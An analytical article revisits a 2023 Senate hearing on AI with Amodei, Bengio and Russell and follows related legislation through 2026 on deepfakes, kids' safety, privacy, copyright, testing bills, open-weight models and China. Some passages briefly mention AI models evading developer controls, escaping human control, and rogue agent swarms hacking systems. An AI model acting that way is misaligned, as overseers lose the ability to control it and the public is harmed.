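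YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the penalties would lead platforms to remove lawful material. This problem is more serious than any gap in the list of exemptions, because a platform that could owe $750,000 for leaving a video up, and little or nothing for taking it down, has no reason to check whether the video is parody.

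On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Cruz had voted for it in committee, but he now raised concerns about satire, wondering whether the AI videos that President Trump shares, or jokes from The Onion, might break the law. "I am happy to work with you," he told Blackburn. "But at least as of now, I object." Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who sponsors the bill, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is," Raw Story reported.

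Blackburn has also presented the bill as protection against scams. She said AI should not give scammers "a free pass," according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). But the bill would do little for the grandmother in Klobuchar's example, because the new right would belong to the granddaughter whose voice the scammer copied, and she would have to find him before she could sue. The ban on deepfake products also might not cover a general-purpose voice generator that a scammer misused.

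### Data for researchers

Klobuchar's last subject was the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill to make social media companies share data with researchers. Russell said he had spent three years negotiating an agreement with a large platform, which then said it didn't want to go ahead. When he told the head of the digital division at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, he learned he was about the tenth person with the same story. Klobuchar responded that it sounded like "we don't really have 3 years to spare on AI."

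She asked why a clear mandate would help. Russell said the systems that choose what people see on social media affect hundreds of millions of users in similar ways, so they can shift public opinion even if nobody intends it. The companies can study this with their own data, but governments and outside researchers can't. Bengio added that many academics have no commercial ties and need to protect their reputations, which makes them fairly good judges.

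Amodei agreed that transparency mattered, but his example was Anthropic's own research into why AI systems make the decisions they do, which doesn't give outsiders access. The bill was about social media, so the data access Blumenthal hoped AI researchers would get would have needed another law. The bill expired in January 2025 without reaching the Senate floor.

### Blackburn on unintended harm and privacy

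Blackburn told Amodei that he had seemed "a little aggravated" by Hawley's questions about ethical AI. Senators worried, she said, because social media had harmed children and put them in touch with drug dealers and pedophiles, though nobody had built it to do so, and Congress was now trying to clean up. Hawley suspected that companies would define ethics to suit their profits. Blackburn's argument is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if a company means well.

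The Kids Online Safety Act, which she wrote with Blumenthal, takes the same approach. It would give platforms a duty of care to prevent certain harms to minors. She hoped the committee would approve it that week, and it did. The full Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

The duty of care has held up the Kids Online Safety Act again in 2026. Blumenthal called a revised House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). The House still passed its package, without the duty, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). A Senate committee then unanimously approved the senators' version in August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). When Blumenthal sought unanimous consent on the floor that autumn, Rand Paul,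 a Kentucky Republican, objected. Members of both chambers call the duty of care a red line (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026). By mid-November, senators were hoping to attach online safety measures to the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

On privacy, Blackburn said the United States was behind the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and asked Russell whether a federal standard would help. He didn't answer yes or no, but said AI companies should have to disclose when they harvest people's conversations. He guessed that users would immediately abandon a system if they were told it did this. Blackburn then asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. Russell said "No" and agreed that Congress would have to mandate a structure. She did not ask Amodei,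 the only witness from the industry.

By default, OpenAI had since stopped harvesting conversations only from customers using its programming interface. ChatGPT users had to opt out, though Russell believed the harvesting had stopped. Anthropic adopted a similar opt-out for consumers in 2025. Neither company lost large numbers of users, which suggests that disclosure alone protects people less than Russell expected.

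His better proposal was to guarantee that a system would be "oblivious," a technical term meaning that it forgets everything a person tells it. He wanted browsers and other devices to offer this too. Unlike a disclosure, the guarantee would protect people who never read the terms. It would also stop a company's secrets from reaching a competitor through a chatbot that both use. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. The most prominent attempt after the hearing, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in the House in June 2024.

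Russell brought up robocalls to show that a law also needs enforcement. He understood it to be a federal crime to robocall people on the Do Not Call list, and estimated that companies committed hundreds of billions of these crimes a year, or possibly a trillion. "Every day. Yes," said Blackburn. The estimate is far too high, since a trillion a year would be about 3,000 calls for every person in the country, and the penalties are mostly civil rather than criminal. His basic point still holds, and it is a good reply to Amodei's remark that voice scams are already illegal. But Blackburn took it as proof that existing law was not sufficient for AI, although the example mainly shows a need for enforcement.

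### Nashville's musicians

Blackburn said AI was good for Tennessee's car makers and health companies, but that the state's musicians, writers and actors had "a different set of issues." When the country singer Martina McBride tried to build a country playlist on Spotify, she had to refresh the suggestions 13 times before a song by a woman appeared. Blackburn said a band in Nashville could have a great night in a honky-tonk on Lower Broad and end up with a record deal, but playlists that leave out women or new artists would limit that chance. She also objected to Jukebox, OpenAI's experimental music generator, saying that training it on an artist's songs to imitate their sound would rob the artist of the ability to be paid.

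Blackburn asked how creative people would still make a living. Russell offered no remedy, saying he was "not really an expert on copyright at all," and recommended Pam Samuelson, a colleague at Berkeley, for a future hearing. He thought existing law would cover an AI-generated song that reproduced an existing melody, but said the law otherwise "simply wasn't ready" for AI. Blackburn's time then ran out.

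Blackburn's examples need different remedies. Copyright law doesn't govern which songs Spotify suggests. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gave people a right to their voice and likeness, and the NO FAKES Act borrows from it, including a provision for record labels. Such a right would help a singer whose voice a machine had cloned, but not a songwriter whose work had only been used as training data.

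Court rulings have been mixed for those songwriters. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic didn't need permission to train on books, because training was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The payment was for the pirated copies, so a company that buys one copy of each book could owe far less.

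Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that AI companies would often lose if authors could show that a flood of machine-made work was ruining the market for their own. Blackburn had feared something similar for Nashville. Some music companies have chosen licensing deals instead. Universal made one with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner made one with Udio's rival Suno a month later. How much of that money reaches a new band on Lower Broad depends on whether the band has a contract and what it says.

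Blackburn, who ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026, tried to advance several of her causes together by negotiating a package with the White House. It would override some state AI laws in return for the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and age checks. According to Raw Story, Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that summer that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

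## Where the witnesses gave different answers

The three witnesses rarely contradicted one another. More often, one would say "I completely agree" and then recommend something different, and the senators usually moved on. The witnesses differed most over whether AI needed a new agency, how soon the dangers would arrive, what to do about models that anyone can download, how to treat China, and who should pay for safety research.

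### A new agency or an existing one

Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell had no doubt that the US would need an agency, because he expected AI to account for most of the country's economic output. Bengio agreed, and later added that Congress can't predict which rules it will need in a year or two, and that other countries would need a single American body to coordinate with. Amodei said he was "very agnostic" about whether to create an agency or extend the powers of existing ones, as long as it happened fast.

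Hawley thanked the witnesses and asked about personal data. He did not endorse an agency that day, and the "bipartisan unanimity" that Blumenthal celebrated was only about the need for federal guidance. But Hawley wasn't hostile to an agency. In *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), which his office released seven weeks earlier, he had proposed licences for companies working on generative AI. Someone would have to issue those licences, but he did not say who.

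On 8 September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal announced a framework for AI legislation. The document, from Blumenthal's office, proposed that an "independent oversight body" license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or high-risk systems such as facial recognition. Companies would have to test models before release and report serious incidents. The body's staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against the regulatory capture that Blumenthal had worried about. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

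Two years later, the two senators proposed a more modest bill for testing AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a seven-year testing program inside the Energy Department. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without taking part would have to pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not require systems to pass the tests, so a company could take part, receive a terrible report and still release its model. Licences and a new agency appear only as options for a plan that the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days.

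This is closer to Amodei's position than to Russell's or Bengio's because it would use an existing department and start within 90 days, but it is weaker than the pass-or-fail tests Amodei asked for in 2023.

In September 2026 the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signaled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. In separate talks, Klobuchar, Cruz and Senate Majority Leader John Thune were still arguing over who should run the safety tests, according to Stan. Hawley returned to lawsuits at a hearing on 30 September, promoting a coming bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

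Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published that October, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Hashim wrote that the court would rule "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves.

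Hashim also pointed out that Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or define a safe model. That fits poorly with Amodei's 2023 request for rules with "some living element," because only Congress could tighten these rules. Bengio wanted an agency because Congress can't keep rewriting the law as the technology changes, and Congress's record since the hearing supports him. The Energy Department program would provide better evidence, because after a year of testing Congress could see whether an existing department can hire enough experts and keep its tests up to date.

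### How soon

Blumenthal combined two forecasts when he said everyone agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Amodei's forecast of two to three years was about biological weapons. Amodei said current models could supply some of the knowledge that would-be attackers can't find on Google or in textbooks, though "incompletely and unreliably." He expected models to fill in all the missing pieces by 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024. He thought truly autonomous AI would take longer, but perhaps not much longer.

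Bengio estimated that superhuman AI was a few years to a couple of decades away. Russell gave no date. He thought language models were a piece of the puzzle, but that nobody yet knew how they fitted in.

Amodei's biological forecast is the easiest to check. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, noted that several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out such help.

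Failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists, however. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of those with language models and 7 percent of those without completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant. Amodei was about right on when companies would start treating the danger as real, but the trial does not support his prediction that models would fill in every missing piece. It tested models from mid-2025, and today's are far better. Repeating the trial with current models, with their safeguards removed, would test the prediction most directly, but it would not show how much AI helps a trained biologist.

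On autonomy, Blumenthal and Hawley's 2026 letter cites "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems." If that description is fair, Amodei was right that autonomous systems would soon follow. Bengio's range is too wide to judge yet. AI now outperforms human experts in parts of mathematics, but whether it is superhuman depends on the definition. The senators' 2025 bill defines superintelligence by three criteria that evaluators could test. The system must match or exceed people at most tasks, work alone for long stretches towards broad goals, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

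### Models anyone can download

Blumenthal's last question was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The senators and witnesses called them "open source." Seven weeks earlier, he and Hawley had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released to approved researchers in February. Within days of that release, the full model had appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

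In a letter published by Senator Hawley's office (2023), Blumenthal and Hawley wrote that Meta appeared to have done no "meaningful risk assessment" before releasing LLaMA. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it. This example is weak because anyone can write such a note without AI. Their better argument was that a company can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, but has no control over copies that criminals have already downloaded.

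In the letter, the senators also emphasized the benefits of openness. Outside researchers can find and fix faults in a model they can examine, which is harder with a closed system like GPT-4. The senators warned that centralizing AI expertise "threatens to further entrench incumbent tech firms." This is close to what Hawley called "the true nightmare" at the hearing, so restricting open models would worsen one of his main worries.

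VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that some experts thought the letter threatened open-source AI. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, said officials dislike open source because it is harder to control, and that some makers of closed models "would rather just see [it] go away," according to the R Street Institute's piece of the same title. Thierer's comment about these companies is a reason to examine Amodei's answer carefully, since Amodei sells a closed model.

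Amodei was less critical of open models than Bengio. He said the risks of those released so far were "relatively limited" and that he wasn't sure he objected to them. He worried about what would happen as the models grew, because their developers couldn't monitor their use, change them or cut off a user. He wanted to challenge supporters of open release to find guardrails that are harder to remove.

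Bengio had earlier suggested halting large releases, but he now asked the government to define what counts as a dangerous system and ensure that future releases were carefully evaluated first. He also wanted universities to have ethics boards for AI, as they do for medicine. Russell wanted to be able to trace a harmful output to the model that produced it, and that model to its source. He compared releasing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, where a warning on the packet would not free the seller from liability.

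Open models have since nearly caught up. Sebastian Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models this December. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If dangerous abilities spread at that pace, safeguards on closed models delay the danger by only a few months.

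These figures strengthen Amodei's warning but weaken the case for all three remedies. Bengio thought governments could act because very few companies could train such models. But the best American open model is about six months behind the closed ones, and if American releases were banned, anyone could still download the more capable Chinese model. The senators' 2025 bill counts an open-source release as deployment, but its fine of $1 million a day is hard to collect from a company in Beijing. Russell's liability rule would also be hard to enforce against such a company.

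Researchers have made some progress on Amodei's challenge. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject through extensive further training, although it could still use such information when a user supplied it. If that works on the largest models, there will be much less reason to restrict them. Evidence is also missing on how often criminals succeed with an open model where a closed one would have stopped them. Collecting it would require the tracing that Russell wanted.

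### Taiwan, chips and China

Hawley began his second turn by asking where most AI chips are made. Amodei named TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Hawley then asked about restricting or banning components made in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong hands. Anthropic had published a post that day about protecting models from theft by governments and criminals.

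Hawley asked what would happen to AI if China successfully invaded Taiwan. Amodei said only that a very large fraction of chips passed through the island. Russell said that if it happened tomorrow "we would be in a huge amount of trouble," and that he understood there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories to keep them from China. Hawley replied that this was the best-case scenario, and concluded that the United States should decouple its supply chain from China wherever it could.

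That doesn't follow from his example, because a country that bought nothing from China would still run short of chips if TSMC's factories were destroyed. It would need factories somewhere else, and Amodei thought those would take five to seven years to build, too long to be ready for the dangers he expected. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about four and a half years to go from its announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024, so he was only slightly too pessimistic. Russell mentioned that Intel was also building in Germany, but Intel canceled that project in 2025. Taiwan still makes most of the most advanced chips.

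Hawley's June principles would have blocked transfers of AI technology both to and from China. The September framework covered only transfers to China and other adversaries, the direction Amodei cared about. Hawley revived the import ban in his own bill in January 2025, but the bill has not become law.

When Blumenthal asked who was closest to the United States in AI, Russell named Britain for basic research. He had visited China's main laboratories a month earlier and thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said the Chinese were mostly building inferior copies of American systems, and that of 50 leading startups he had seen there, about 40 sold mainly to state security. He also said China was ruining its universities by making researchers meet publication targets.

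Russell's description of Chinese models is now out of date, because Kimi is only months behind. China remains much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. So Amodei was right that chips are a bottleneck, but this has not kept Chinese models far behind.

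Copying may explain part of this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Kimi's maker, Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Unlike the theft Amodei described at the hearing, this would not have required breaking into a server. The possibility of copying also makes it hard to judge how capable China is on its own. If American companies stopped the copying and the gap then widened, Russell's 2023 view would look more accurate than it does now.

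Bengio was less interested in who was ahead. He wanted every country to follow basic safety rules, since a rogue developer could move abroad and "viruses don't see any border." He thought China should be the first country to reach agreement with, but he would share research on countermeasures only with allies and keep some of it secret. Hawley could have accepted this approach without giving up his trade restrictions, though China might be less willing to negotiate with a country that was imposing them.

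Presidents Biden and Xi set one encouraging precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the statement required neither side to give anything up and included no inspections. Bengio's proposal would require both China and the United States to let outsiders check their most capable models.

### Who pays for safety research

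Bengio asked for the most money. He wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable, some of it in nonprofit laboratories overseen jointly by several governments. The laboratories would be nonprofit because he didn't want to mix defending humanity with making a profit. He wanted several countries involved in case one of them stopped being a democracy while it had power over a superhuman AI.

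Amodei made a smaller request, for public money to measure risks better. The money would go to NIST, the federal standards agency, and the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. Russell relied mainly on recalls to make companies do the research themselves.

Russell said private investment, at $10 billion a month, was ten times the National Science Foundation's budget. That is roughly right for a full year of investment, since $120 billion is about 12 times the foundation's 2023 budget of about $9.9 billion. A listener could easily have thought he meant one month's investment, which only roughly equaled that budget. Senator Cruz's figures imply a lower total of about $5 billion a month, which would make a year's investment about six times the budget.

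Bengio's target looks hard to reach under either ratio. On Russell's figures, matching the industry would have cost $120 billion a year. When Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit safety laboratory, in June 2025, it had about $30 million from donors, enough to match the industry's investment at that rate for a little over two hours. Amodei's request would cost far less, but Congress has provided little money for that either. It gave NIST's AI safety institute $10 million for 2024, and the senators' 2025 bill would create a testing program without authorizing any money for it.

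Recalls would cost the government much less, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A company that fears a recall has good reason to study its own systems, but little reason to pay for defenses against somebody else's. Bengio wanted the laboratories he proposed to develop those defenses. The government would also need Amodei's tests to decide whether a company had fixed the fault.

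Russell may still be right that the threat of a recall would lead companies to spend more on safety than Congress will ever provide in funding. There is no direct evidence, because no American law has yet forced an AI company to withdraw a model. Congress could get some by requiring companies to publish what they spend on safety research and checking whether they spend more after the first recall.
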